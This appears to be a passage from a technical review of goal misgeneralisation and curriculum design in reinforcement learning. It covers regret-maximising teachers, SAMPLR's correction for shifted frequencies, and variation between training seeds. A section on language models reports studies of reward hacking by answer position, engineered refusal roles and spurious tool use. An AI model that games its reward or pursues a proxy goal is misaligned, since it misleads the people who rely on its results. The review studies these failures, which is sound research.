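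The minimax regret theorem also assumes more of the optimiser than the other theorem does. It assumes that the trained policy is within ε in the worst level, which is harder to achieve than being within ε on average. If the teacher falls short of the largest regret by δ at equilibrium, the guarantee weakens only from ε to ε + δ.

The guarantee can become vacuous when the learner can't see the whole level, as in the earlier T-shaped mazes. The shortfall in testing can then exceed ε by as much as the lowest achievable maximum regret minus the lowest achievable average regret in testing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest the refinement by Beukman and colleagues as a remedy.

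### Possible and likely goals

The theorem about average return shows that a near-optimal policy can have the wrong goal, but not that training is likely to produce such a policy. The policies within 0.01 of the best average return include one that always takes the mouse to the cheese and many that fail only for some cheese positions. Which of these training finds depends on the learner's inductive bias (its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others), which the theorem doesn't model.

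Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this tendency directly. They trained 108 agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes, and trained some of them again on a different object. Training on only one target did not determine whether an agent should value redness or crosses. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

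In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. The goal an agent learns therefore depends on how noticeable each feature is and on the order of training, as well as on how rare the distinguishing levels are.

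### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three environments, each a grid of 13 by 13 cells with random walls.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
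| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key. When keys are scarce, a mouse that pursues keys as a goal does nearly as well as one that collects them only to open chests. But with ten keys and three chests, the key-seeking mouse wastes time collecting keys it can't use. Classifying levels by their numbers of keys and chests is only approximate, because how much the two mice's performance differs also depends on where the objects are.

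The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every policy on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomisation with two teachers that maximise regret. Robust PLR stores random levels with high estimated regret, and ACCEL also edits them. In the main experiments, ACCEL could change features such as the walls or the starting position, but could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one.

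Each teacher used two estimates of regret. The sampled estimate is the highest return ever achieved on the level minus the current policy's average return. The exact estimate replaces the highest observed return with the true maximum, which a program calculates from shortest paths. In Keys and Chests, the program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the true goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, both teachers succeeded at 1% with either estimate, and some combinations succeeded at lower values. ACCEL with exact maximum returns was robust in all three environments at every positive value of α, down to one level in 100,000. The other combinations failed below some threshold, and robust PLR with sampled estimates was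 generally the least robust.

The failures were cases of goal misgeneralisation, not poor navigation. The policies that did badly on distinguishing levels had high returns on the usual levels, and they scored well on distinguishing levels when judged by the proxy goal instead.

The teachers chose distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have, with one exception in Keys and Chests. This matters most when α is tiny. With the study's settings, domain randomisation goes through about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. At α = 0.001%, only about 16 of them are distinguishing, and the mouse trains on each once. ACCEL draws about as many random levels, but it can store the distinguishing ones, train on them repeatedly and make edited copies.

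Longer training partly makes up for rare levels. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation with α at 0.1% gradually learned the true goal when training continued beyond 200 million steps. This fits the theory, since longer training should reduce ε. But at lower values of α, domain randomisation was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. Training with a teacher took about twice as long per step as domain randomisation, which is too small a difference to explain this result.

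These thresholds depend on the environment. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse's input marked the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in only one, to make the proxy goal easier to learn. With one channel for each, every method was fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding channels for the dish made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the teachers' results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a platform game, making 2% of the training levels distinguishing ones was enough to prevent the problem.

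The trained policies did not meet the minimax regret theorem's guarantee, which covers every level. The researchers tested one policy per setting in Cheese in the Corner by moving the cheese around a fixed maze. More advanced teachers produced policies that found the cheese in more positions, but these policies still failed to find it in some.

The experiments also included teachers that minimise return. For most values of α, around 80% of the levels these teachers stored in Cheese in the Corner were unsolvable, compared with 18% of the usual random levels. The resulting policies did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. This agrees with another theorem in the paper, which shows that maximin also permits goal misgeneralisation if the best achievable return is low in some levels.

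### When the teacher overlooks the rare levels

In Keys and Chests, domain randomisation did better than ACCEL with sampled estimates. The teacher did not increase the share of distinguishing levels, apparently because the mouse had rarely done well on them. Chests are scarce in those levels, so the mouse is unlikely to open all three by chance, and the highest recorded return then understates the best possible return.

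Suppose the mouse has never opened more than one chest in a distinguishing level and now opens one on average. The sampled estimate of regret is 0, although the true regret is about 2. In a usual level where the mouse once opened three chests and now averages two, the estimate is 1. A teacher using these estimates prioritises the usual level, where the mouse can't learn that spare keys are worthless.

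ACCEL suffered more from this bias than robust PLR did. The researchers suggest that its flexibility became a disadvantage. A teacher that can copy and edit levels can also fill its store with the wrong ones more quickly. ACCEL learned the true goal when it used exact maximum returns, so the problem was the estimate, not the objective. The newer estimate by Mead and colleagues helped greatly in mazes with a key and a locked door, but those experiments measured whether agents could solve the mazes, not which goal they had learned.

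### Levels that training never contains

If α is 0, random sampling never produces a distinguishing level, and edits that preserve the type of level can't produce one either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested other editing rules for ACCEL, each with 12 small edits per level:

- One rule ended with an edit that made the level distinguishing with probability α and non-distinguishing otherwise. This did worse than the original rule, because most edited copies of a distinguishing level lost the feature that made it useful.
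- Another applied edits of this kind at random, and about 35% of the edited levels received none. Its results fell between those of the other two.
- An unrestricted rule ended by moving the cheese to a random position, or by choosing at random whether keys or chests would be scarce. It filled the store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with both estimates of regret.

The success of unrestricted edits is weaker evidence for minimax regret than it may seem. In Cheese in the Corner, moving the cheese to a random cell nearly always creates a distinguishing level, so ACCEL had many to choose from. Policies trained with domain randomisation also learn the true goal when at least 10% of the training levels are distinguishing. A developer who thinks of moving the cheese could simply include such levels in the training distribution. The regret-maximising teacher is more valuable when the developer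 can vary many features of the levels and doesn't know which ones separate the goals.

The distinguishing levels in training can also cover a narrower range than those in testing. In one experiment, the training generator placed the cheese only within a small square around the corner, while the tests placed it anywhere. Domain randomisation had low returns for every size of square tested. The teachers again increased the share of distinguishing levels, but prevented the failure in only some cases.

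If no level distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended one, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly has zero regret in every level the teacher can choose, so minimax regret can't rule it out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Language models that write environments as code, like the one Sygkounas and colleagues used, would still have to produce a level in which the two goals require different behaviour.

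### Rewards that are wrong in rare levels

Minimax regret also requires the reward to be correct on distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that it may fail, because designers are most likely to misspecify the reward in rare cases.

A regret-maximising teacher can make such an error worse. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on human judgements of mazes that all have the cheese in the corner, and the model learns to reward reaching the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the cheese gets no reward, so its measured regret is nearly 1. The teacher then keeps selecting these levels until the mouse learns to ignore the cheese. Domain randomisation would use the same faulty reward, but only a fraction α of its levels would have the cheese outside the corner.

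*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low worst-case regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions for which the resulting policy can have high regret. This happens mainly because the policy's behaviour shifts during training towards situations that were rare in the reward model's data. Penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point don't remove the problem.

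Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret should become more effective as AI systems improve, because a more capable teacher will be better at finding or constructing rare levels with high regret. This is plausible if the reward is correct, but a more capable teacher will also be better at finding the levels where an incorrect reward is most misleading.

### Similar failures in language models

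Goal misgeneralisation also occurs outside mazes and reinforcement learning. The post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* describes how Gopher, a DeepMind language model, asked redundant questions when evaluating arithmetic expressions, after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A learned to choose by position. Here α = 0, because no training question distinguished choosing the correct answer from choosing the first one.

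Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained a small language model to answer questions in one of two roles, chosen about equally often. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The questions are the same under both labels. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and reduced accuracy on those labelled B from 40% to zero.

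The model still had the knowledge needed for the B questions, but training had made it choose Alice every time. The experiment shows that a language model can improve in training while failing completely elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues designed the two roles to produce this result, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used a less artificial starting point. They trained a language model to answer 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematical problems, for which it isn't. Every factual question carried an irrelevant tag that looked like data from a web index. When they added the tag to school mathematics problems in testing, the model searched the web for 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag.

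In other runs, Yang and colleagues attached tags suggesting computer code to the mathematical problems. These tags caused little or no unnecessary use of a Python tool on factual questions. They attribute the difference to competence, because the model improved greatly on factual questions during training but hardly at all on mathematics. Further tests showed that the tag's meaning matters too, since a code-related tag on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The link between competence and shortcuts remains tentative because the evidence covers only two kinds of task.

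A teacher that maximised regret might not have found this failure. The model's accuracy on the school problems was 83.0% with the web tag and 84.4% without it, because it could search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. A reward for correct answers alone would therefore do little to steer the teacher towards tagged problems. Yang and colleagues instead changed the reward by having a second language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and subtracting half the reward for a correct answer for each unnecessary use. The unnecessary searches almost disappeared, and accuracy did not fall.

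*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a remedy that needs no distinguishing examples. In one test, a language model learned to rate the sentiment of reviews from data in which every review that mentioned food was positive. An instruction during training told the model to rely on this pattern, so that the model would rely on it less once the instruction was removed. The developer must know about the pattern to write such an instruction. A regret-maximising teacher could work without that knowledge if it could find or generate negative reviews that mention food and had correct ratings for them. None of these language-model studies tested such a teacher.

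## Keeping chance events at their real frequency

A teacher that keeps returning to rare levels makes them common in training. This did no harm in the cheese mazes, where the mouse could see the cheese. But it can make a policy worse when the policy has to act before its observations show which kind of level it is in, because the best action then depends on how common each kind is.

### Driving on a road that may be icy

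Suppose a self-driving car can't see whether the road is icy and has to choose a speed.

| | Return on dry road | Return on ice | Average with 1% ice | Average with 50% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | −45 |
| Drive slowly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If ice has probability p, driving fast returns 10 − 110p on average, which is more than the 6 from driving slowly as long as p is below 4/110, or about 3.6%. A car trained on a curriculum with 50% ice therefore learns to drive slowly. On real roads with 1% ice, driving slowly returns 2.9 less per trip on average than driving fast.

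The problem disappears if the car can see the ice. The best policy is then to drive fast on dry roads and slowly on icy ones, whether the curriculum has 50% ice or 1%. The proportion of ice can still affect whether training finds this policy. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a study of language-model agents, analyses a choice between two actions in two visible contexts. It proves that a basic training method learns to use the context if the two contexts are sufficiently balanced in training. If they aren't, the policy acquires a general preference for one action and generalises poorly. A teacher that shows extra ice may therefore help when the ice is visible.

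When the ice is hidden, even minimax regret is too cautious. Driving fast on ice has a regret of 106, and driving slowly on a dry road has a regret of 4. The random policy that minimises the maximum regret drives fast on only 3.6% of trips. Its expected regret is at most 3.85 on either kind of road, but with 1% ice its average return is 6.1, compared with 8.9 for always driving fast. Accepting the lower return may be reasonable if the developer has no idea how common ice is, but not if they have the weather records.

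### Curriculum-induced covariate shift

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. Let θ be the parameters of a level, P̄ their real distribution, and P their distribution under the teacher at equilibrium. Let τ be the history of observations and actions so far. The real expected return of continuing with policy π after τ is proportional to the sum over all θ of

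P̄(θ) × (probability of τ in level θ) × (return of π after τ in level θ).

A learner trained on the curriculum maximises the same sum with P in place of P̄. The shift is harmful if, after some history, the two sums have different best policies.

Jiang and colleagues show that the shift makes no difference once the history identifies the level, provided that P and P̄ have the same support. Only one θ is then possible, so its frequency doesn't matter. The support condition is necessary because a teacher that never chooses icy roads gives the car no chance to learn how to drive on them, even if the car can see the ice. Jiang and colleagues assume shared support throughout and address the parameters that the history leaves uncertain, which they call aleatoric. A parameter can be aleatoric because the event it describes is random or because finding out its value is impractical.

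Most histories contain some information about the chance event. Suppose a frost warning appears on 90% of icy days and 10% of dry ones. If 1% of days are icy, the chance of ice is about 8% after a warning and 0.1% without one, so the car should slow down only after a warning. Its average return is then 9.46. In a curriculum with 50% ice, the chance of ice is 90% after a warning and 10% without one. Both are above the 3.6% threshold for slowing down, so the car learns to drive slowly even without a warning.

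### Real frequencies on levels the teacher chose

The simplest remedy is to draw the hidden parameters from their real distribution instead of letting the teacher choose them. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. The teacher can still choose the shape of the road, but only about 1% of trips are icy, so the car gets little practice at recovering from a skid.

Another option is to train on extra icy trips and correct for them with importance weights. *FIRE* (2022) applies such weights to server failures, and *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies them to high-risk situations. The extra trips make the average less noisy, and the weights correct it so that ice has no more influence on the policy than it would at its real frequency.

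Jiang and colleagues' own method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the teacher choose the hidden parameters too and corrects what the learner is taught to expect from them. It builds on robust PLR, which replays stored levels with high estimated regret. Their driving test shows how it works. Each track consists of tiles, and each tile has invisible ice with probability q. The real distribution of q is Beta(1, 15), which has a mean of about 6%. Suppose the teacher has picked a very icy track, and 5 of the first 20 tiles had ice. One training step then goes as follows:

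1. A second simulator copies the exact physical state of the first, including the car's position and speed.
2. The algorithm updates the distribution of q by Bayes' rule to Beta(1 + 5, 15 + 15), which has a mean of about 17%. It redraws the ice on all unvisited tiles of the second simulator from this distribution, ignoring where the teacher put it.
3. The policy chooses an action, such as accelerating, and the second simulator carries it out. If the redrawn tile is dry, the car speeds up, even if the teacher's tile has ice.
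4. The algorithm uses the resulting reward and next state, called a fictitious transition, to update the policy and to estimate regret.
5. The car moves on along the teacher's track, and the process repeats.

The teacher thus controls which situations the car gets into, such as sliding towards a bend, but the car learns what is likely to happen next from the real frequencies.

This works because a policy can respond differently to every history, so the best action after one history doesn't depend on how often the teacher produces another. Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal on fictitious transitions is also optimal at the real frequencies, after every history that occurs in training. They also prove that when the teacher maximises regret, the policy at equilibrium is within ε of optimal in every level that can really occur, whereas training directly on real levels brings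 it within ε only on average.

The guarantee applies only to each action's average result over the redrawn facts. In the example with 1% ice and no warning, always driving fast fully satisfies it, even though the return is −100 whenever there is ice. SAMPLR therefore gives up minimax regret's protection against the icy case in exchange for a policy that makes the best use of the information available to it.

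### Fruit and black ice

Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea in a game in which the learner crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the learner can't tell which. A correct apple earns a reward of 3, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing. Apples are correct in 70% of levels, so always eating the banana earns 3.0 on average and always eating the apple earns 2.1.

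The apple becomes the better choice once it is correct in more than 10/13 (about 77%) of levels, so a small shift can reverse the decision. A regret-maximising teacher can also increase regret by repeatedly changing which fruit is correct, as it did with the position of the goal in the T-shaped maze.

The share of apple levels under robust PLR swung widely, and its learners had the lowest returns. Domain randomisation kept the right share of apples but made little progress with the rooms, and its average return levelled off at about 1.0 after 200 million steps. Robust PLR with the share of apples fixed at 70% learned to choose the banana consistently and solved levels with more rooms. SAMPLR is the same as naive grounding in this game, because the correct fruit affects only the last reward. The ungrounded teacher did less damage in additional tests where apples were correct in 50% or 30%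 of levels, which are further from the tipping point.

In the second test, a car on an icy tile can neither accelerate nor brake, so ice affects the whole drive. The learners trained for 5 million steps on random tracks and then drove on copies of Formula One circuits. The table gives average returns over ten runs, with standard errors.

| Share of icy tiles | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
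|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

SAMPLR and naive grounding did equally well on the real distribution. SAMPLR was significantly better than all the baselines at ice rates of 40% and above, but under Beta(1, 15) fewer than one track in 2,000 is that icy. A developer who trusts the distribution and cares about average return has little reason to prefer SAMPLR, which took 42 hours per run instead of 24. SAMPLR is more useful in extreme weather, or when tracks are icier than the developer assumed.

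Robust PLR did worst, and its teacher showed the car less ice than domain randomisation did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ice appeared less often because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, so there is more return to lose on them. This shift is the opposite of the one in the icy-road example, so the experiment is not evidence that regret-maximising teachers make cars too cautious.

### Cautious cars in dangerous traffic

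Better evidence of excessive caution comes from traffic simulators in which a generator makes other vehicles behave dangerously. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares four driving policies in the same dangerous traffic.

| Training traffic | Average speed | Route completed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 8.77 | 62% | 44% |
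| Attacks from CAT, an earlier generator | 6.85 | 58% | 37% |
| Attacks from fixed rules | 5.99 | 50% | 33% |
| Attacks of varying strength from the paper's method, SAGE | 8.98 | 69% | 31% |

The policies trained on CAT's attacks and on rule-based attacks crashed less than the one trained on recorded traffic, but they drove more slowly and completed less of the route. SAGE's policy had neither drawback, so training on hard cases doesn't have to make driving overcautious. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), training on generated attacks reduced failures in unseen scenarios by 30% to 37.5%. The policy also accelerated less in those scenarios, which the paper presents as a sign of more conservative driving.

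The cause may be scenes in which a collision is unavoidable, rather than wrong frequencies, as Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula*. The learner gains nothing useful from these scenes, as with the walled-off mazes, and they also make the car overly cautious. The researchers adjusted the generator to favour dangerous scenes that a rule-based expert driver can handle, and trained the policy on those that best matched its current ability. The resulting policies had fewer collisions and completed more of their routes in both normal and dangerous traffic. None of these three studies separates the effect of impossible scenes from that of making rare dangers common.

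### Samples instead of known frequencies

SAMPLR needs the real distribution of the hidden parameters and a simulator that can be reset to an exact state. The driving experiment also used a perfect second simulator and exact Bayesian updating. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers without these could learn a model of the environment and estimate the distribution from samples, but did not test either approach.

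Later methods start from a sample of real levels. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) used 512 mazes in which green moss tends to lie near the goal and lava far from it. The learner sees only its immediate surroundings, so moss is its best clue to the goal's location. Random edits to a maze can destroy this relation. DRED therefore trains a generative model on the 512 mazes and creates new ones by blending pairs of them. It gradually raises the share of new mazes but keeps using the originals throughout.

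Garcin and colleagues define the ShiftGap to measure the harm from a teacher's choices. It is the learner's average return on the levels as the teacher samples them, minus its average return when every original level counts equally. ACCEL and robust PLR generally had larger gaps than DRED. On 2,048 held-out mazes, DRED's return was 1.2 times that of the next best method. On 448 unusual mazes that still followed the moss rule, it solved twice as many as domain randomisation, which came second. Starting ACCEL from the 512 real mazes was not enough, because its edits soon moved the training distribution away from them. A version that held back the edited mazes early in training did much better.

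Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GACL*, combined a PAIRED-style teacher with a sample of tasks from the target distribution. At each step, the robot gets one of these tasks with a fixed probability and otherwise a task from the teacher. A wheeled robot reached its goal in 82% of trials and a four-legged one in 79%. Without the sampled tasks, the rates fell to 76% and 74%, about the same as for an earlier curriculum method that also lacked them. Both tests were in simulation, and the target tasks came from a program whose workings were hidden from the teacher. Wang and colleagues note that enough examples may be hard to collect in some domains.

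DRED and GACL keep the training levels realistic, but their teachers still influence how often each level appears. Hidden features of a level, such as ice, can therefore still occur at the wrong frequency in training, so neither method has SAMPLR's guarantee.

### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

A policy that is optimal for one set of frequencies may perform poorly if the real frequencies differ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that with exact inference, the assumed distribution over environments fully determines the optimal learning algorithm.

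On the icy road without warnings, misjudging the frequency of ice does no harm if the assumed and real frequencies are on the same side of 3.6%. If the developer assumes 5% ice and the real figure is 1%, the car drives slowly and averages 2.9 less per trip than it would by driving fast. Underestimating ice can be much worse. If the developer assumes 1% and the real figure is 10%, the car drives fast and averages −1, which is 7 less than it would get by driving slowly. At 20% ice, the shortfall is 18. With the minimax regret policy, the shortfall would be about 0.3 at 10% ice and 0.7 at 20%.

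A modest sample can be enough to tell whether ice is more or less frequent than the threshold. If ice occurred on at least 3.6% of trips, the probability of 81 trips in a row without ice would be below 5%. But the sample has to come from the roads and seasons in which the car will drive, so trips in July can't be used to estimate how often ice occurs in January.

Using a distribution over ice rates, as in the driving test, makes the method less sensitive to such errors. A car that meets a lot of ice can infer that the day is unusually icy and slow down. This requires memory, but the network in that test received only the current image, so it couldn't keep count of icy tiles as the theory allows. Jiang and colleagues warn about biased estimates of who a system's users are. A policy trained with SAMPLR on such an estimate may still favour some groups over others.

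## Variation between training runs

Most of the success rates given so far are averages over several training runs. A developer who trains a policy only once can get a result far from the average. The risk is greatest under distribution shift, because runs that look the same on the training distribution can behave very differently elsewhere.

### Data, seeds and evaluation episodes

Chance affects a measured success rate in three ways. The training data or levels are a random draw. The seed, the number that initialises a training run's random number generator, typically sets the policy's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. The evaluation covers a limited number of episodes, so the measured rate may be higher or lower than the policy's true rate. When a simulator generates the levels, the same seed often determines which levels it draws, so the effects of data and seed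 are hard to separate.

Researchers can measure each source of variation by changing one thing at a time. *LODESTAR* (2026) does this for a question-answering system trained by reinforcement learning. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the seed that generates the training data gave a standard deviation of 0.0054 over three runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) keeps the data and the test fixed and changes only the seed used to fine-tune a language model. The variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which doesn't cover differences between runs.

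A figure labelled "seed variance" may not measure variation between training runs. The 1 to 3 points reported in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) come from evaluating the same models five times, without retraining them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares five separate fine-tuning runs but scores each on only 200 to 245 answers, and acknowledges that the spread therefore includes both training and evaluation noise.

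### Five runs of ten trials

Suppose a researcher trains five policies that differ only in their seeds and tests each one ten times in the same maze. They succeed in 0%, 20%, 30%, 70% and 80% of their trials, an average of 40%. If all 50 trials were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

This would be right only if all five policies had the same true success rate. To estimate what the training method achieves on average, the researcher should treat each seed as one observation. The five success rates have a standard deviation of 33.9 points, so the margin is

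2.78 × 33.9 / √5 = 42 points,

where 2.78 is the usual multiplier for five observations. The interval runs from −2% to 82%. A negative success rate is impossible, which shows how rough the formula is with so few seeds.

Running more trials per policy would hardly reduce the margin of error, because chance within the ten trials accounts for only about a seventh of the variance between the five results. With 1,000 trials per policy, the margin would still be about 39 points. Training 20 policies and testing each ten times would reduce it to about 16 points, if the spread of results stayed the same.

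The individual results also matter for comparing methods. Suppose five policies trained by one method average 40% success, with four of them succeeding at least some of the time, while five policies trained by another method never succeed. If the method made no difference, the probability that all four policies with any success came from the first method would be only 2.4%. If the 40% average instead came from two policies that always succeed and three that never do, the corresponding probability would be 22%, which is weak evidence that the first method is better.

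Dennis and colleagues used this design to test PAIRED in mazes. They report 95% intervals in the caption to their chart but don't specify there whether the unit of analysis was the trial or the seed.

### Equal in training, different elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why the spread can grow after a shift. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. ERM gives no basis for choosing among these predictors, so which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the seed.

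One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model. Early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case numbers determine this difference but not β and D separately. If infections grow by 0.25 per day, β = 0.5 with D = 4 fits as well as β = 0.3 with D = 20, but infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and 53% in the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the forecast depended on the initial value of D used in fitting.

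They then trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seeds, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger pretrained network, on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
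| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pixelation made the standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy across training runs about 24 times as large. Unusual settings also reduced its accuracy greatly, but all the runs did about equally badly. A large average drop in accuracy therefore doesn't imply a large spread between runs. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which a misleading feature improves performance on the training data, so every run should learn the same mistake.

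A developer couldn't have found the copies that handled corrupted images best by checking their accuracy on ordinary images. The correlations between performance on ordinary and corrupted images were weak, and all their 95% intervals included zero.

The accuracy of ten classifiers that detected eye disease in retinal photographs also varied more on a camera type absent from the training data. The smaller number of test images for that type did not explain the difference. Two of the classifiers had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

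One experiment used 100 versions of the language model BERT, from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tuning runs each. All of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun referred to. But the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

A policy that learns the wrong goal, like the mouse that heads for the corner instead of the cheese, can be a case of underspecification too.

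### Recent measurements with language models

Methods applied to the same model can differ widely in how much their results vary between seeds. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an image that forms part of a language model's input. On a test of tool use, the method's scores across three seeds ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, while the results of two other fine-tuning methods stayed within 1.6 points. The seed changed only the order of the prompts and the answers sampled during training. On the other four tasks, the new method's standard deviation was 1.7 to 3.1 points.

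Reinforcement learning results can also vary little between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained language models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for those with 7 billion.

In *SD-Search* (2026), which trains language models to use a search engine, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. Much of the larger spread is probably due to that test's small size. Models trained by reinforcement learning varied slightly more between seeds than one trained on worked examples.

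These are ordinary benchmark scores. As the image classifiers show, a small spread on one test doesn't guarantee a small spread after a shift.

### The worst fraction of levels

A method can be consistent between training runs and still do badly in some conditions. Suppose every policy from one method succeeds on 90% of trips on dry roads and 10% on ice. A second method can vary between runs even if each of its policies does equally well on both kinds of road. If half of its policies succeed on every trip and half on only 40%, their worst-case success averages 70%, but a developer who trains once has an even chance of getting a policy that fails on most trips.

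Rutherford and colleagues measure the worst case over conditions by conditional value at risk (CVaR). Mandal used the same quantity as a training objective. Here it is the average success rate on the α% of levels where a policy does worst:

1. Draw 10,000 random solvable levels and run the policy ten times on each.
2. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
3. Run the policy again on those levels and average only the new results.
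4. Repeat this for every seed, then report the mean and its standard error.

Step 3 prevents bad luck from being mistaken for a weakness in the policy. If a policy had a true success rate of exactly 80% on every level, its measured success rate on the worst 1% of levels in step 1 would be about 43% by chance alone. In the new runs, the measured rate on those levels would be about 80%.

The result also depends on whether CVaR is computed before or after averaging over policies. If one policy always fails on level A but always solves level B, and another does the reverse, averaging over the policies first gives a success rate of 50% on both levels. Computing CVaR for each policy separately shows that each has a level it never solves.

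Since every level is solvable, regret measured in successes is the gap between the success rate and 100%. With a small α, CVaR therefore comes close to testing the minimax regret objective, at least for levels that the random generator produces. Sampling by learnability did best on this test, but its advantage depends on the levels. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of obstacles, the advantage remained in robot navigation but disappeared in the mazes.

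CVaR doesn't measure reliability between runs. The standard error in step 4 describes how precisely the researchers know the average, and it shrinks as they add seeds even if individual policies differ greatly. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of seeds gives the standard deviation between runs.

### Whether minimax regret narrows the spread

In theory, minimax regret should make training runs more alike. The earlier guarantee for learners that see the whole level implies that two policies within ε of the minimax regret optimum have returns that differ by at most ε in any level. By contrast, if two policies have average returns within ε of the best, their returns can differ by up to ε/p in a level with probability p. If returns range from 0 to 1 and ε and p are both 0.01, they can differ by the full range.

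This argument assumes that every run gets within ε of the optimum, but whether that happens is largely what a developer worried about seeds wants to know. If hidden information makes some regret unavoidable, the limit on the difference between runs grows by that amount. A teacher can also add variation, because the levels it happens to find early influence what the learner practises later.

Published results don't show a consistent narrowing of the spread between runs. The table gives means, with standard deviations between runs in brackets. For the first three rows, the standard deviations are calculated from the reported standard errors and are approximate because of rounding.

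| Test | Runs per method | Domain randomisation | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy driving, usual amount of ice (return) | 10 | 581 (73) | 543 (66) | not tested |
| Eight test mazes (success) | 8 | 76% (14) | 83% (8) | 86% (6) |
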